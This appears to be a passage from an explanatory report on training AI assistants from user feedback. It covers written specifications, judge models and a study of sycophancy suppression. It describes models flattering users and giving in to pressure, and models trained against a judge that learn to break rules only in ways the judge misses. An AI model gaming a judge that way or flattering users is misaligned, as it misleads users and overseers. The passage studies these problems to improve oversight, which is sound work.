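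The shoppers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the last reader after seeing how the previous one had failed. The shopping model also learned mostly to complete a purchase and got no better at choosing the right product. So the study provides little evidence about how well large assistants would learn people's wishes. But it gives a good reason to check what enters the training data, because a few wrong lessons can do lasting damage when each version learns from the one before.

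### Putting a document between users and training

A company can also keep users' reactions out of the reward and use them to improve a written specification. Someone reads the complaints, decides which ones are justified, and changes the rules and tests. Training then rewards the model for following the rules. The tutoring company did the first half of this when it wrote a rule for checking finished work and added test conversations.

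Developers already train models on such documents. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes teaching reasoning models the text of OpenAI's safety rules. The models first learn from examples of reasoning about the relevant rules, and then from reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that is given those rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible replies.

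With explicit rules, a popular request doesn't automatically change the model. If students ask for full solutions, the company can refuse, and the refusal stands however many of them press thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision from explicit rules, because a reward learned from people's choices inherits the biases in those choices.

But a model that judges whether replies follow a rule is another proxy. Suppose 40 of every 100 replies break the rule and the judge catches 36 of them. It approves the other 64, including four that break the rule. A model trained on the approved replies will then break the rule in about one reply in sixteen, always in ways the judge misses. All of its replies will pass the judge, so more training with the same judge won't remove the remaining violations.

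A bad rubric can also introduce new faults, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with social harmony. The company therefore needs people to read a random sample of the approved replies. It also needs launch tests that don't use the training judge. Ratings are still useful because the company can use an unexpected fall in them to decide which conversations to read first.

Guiding a model with a written document is slower than training it on reactions, and it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the rules. The table compares this method with the others.

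| Method | What the developer learns from | What has to be true | Evidence so far | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The written reward and the situations it was for | The list of possible intentions includes the right one | Small simulated worlds | Too much caution, or a missing intention |
| KL penalty | Distance from the starting model | The starting model is acceptable | Wide use, but results much like early stopping | Rare harmful changes cost little |
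| Early stopping | How fast the proxy is rising | The developer can bound the gap between proxy and goal | A proof, and small simulated worlds | Lost improvement, or harm if the bound is wrong |
| Reward correction | A detector of agreement with false claims | The detector is reliable under training | A proof, but no full training run | Sycophancy stays at its starting level |
| Delayed judgement | Ratings after the consequences | The consequences are visible and complete | Simulations and tests with people | Slow results, and harm nobody notices |
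| Learning from the next message | The user's own words | The user is right about what should change | Small gains from real conversations | The model learns whatever the user wants |
| Sorting complaints | The parts of each message that bear on the task | The model knows what the task requires | Large gains with simulated users, small ones with real users | Unclear feedback and wrongly sorted requests |
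| Learning from finished work | What users wrote themselves | The finished work is good | Higher acceptance in a live coding product | Quick fixes and hidden bugs |
| Written specification | Complaints that people have reviewed | The rules are right and the judge applies them | Use at OpenAI and Anthropic | Judge errors and rules that miss something |

### Correcting too much

A company that has seen its model flatter users may train it to stand firm when they disagree, but users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn to resist pressure without ignoring evidence.

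The study tested four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about facts, claims and mathematics. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it answered wrongly, the user supplied a note with evidence for the correct answer. Before any extra training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note. All four corrected fewer mistakes when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

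Training the models to keep correct answers under pressure made Llama-3.1-8B give in 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test. But the model also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when it saw good evidence. Training only on accepting evidence could have the opposite effect. On maths questions, it made the same model correct 15 points more of its mistakes but give in to pressure 12 points more often.

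Training on both kinds of example at once worked better, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test. Qwen3-8B was initially the most resistant to pressure, but training it to resist made it give in more often on all four tests.

To look for an explanation, Ma and colleagues used one of the tests to identify the 50 neurons in each model most involved in giving in to pressure and the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. The two groups shared between 32 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. A change that weakens one behaviour is therefore likely to weaken the other. Attempts to separate the two brought only modest improvements.

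The evidence in these tests was always correct, so a model that accepted every note would have looked perfectly rational. Real users also cite misleading articles and textbooks they have misread. The tests used small models, and larger ones may be better at distinguishing a good argument from insistence.

The tutoring company saw a mild form of this problem when its new tutor rejected correct solutions that used an unusual method. Rewarding the tutor for standing firm could make such mistakes more common. The company could test for this with four kinds of conversation. In two, the tutor's first answer is right, and the student either insists that it is wrong or offers a misleading argument. In the other two, the first answer is wrong, and the student either insists that it is wrong or shows valid working. A tutor that never changes its answer or always gives in would fail two of the four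 kinds, so it has to recheck the mathematics to pass them all.
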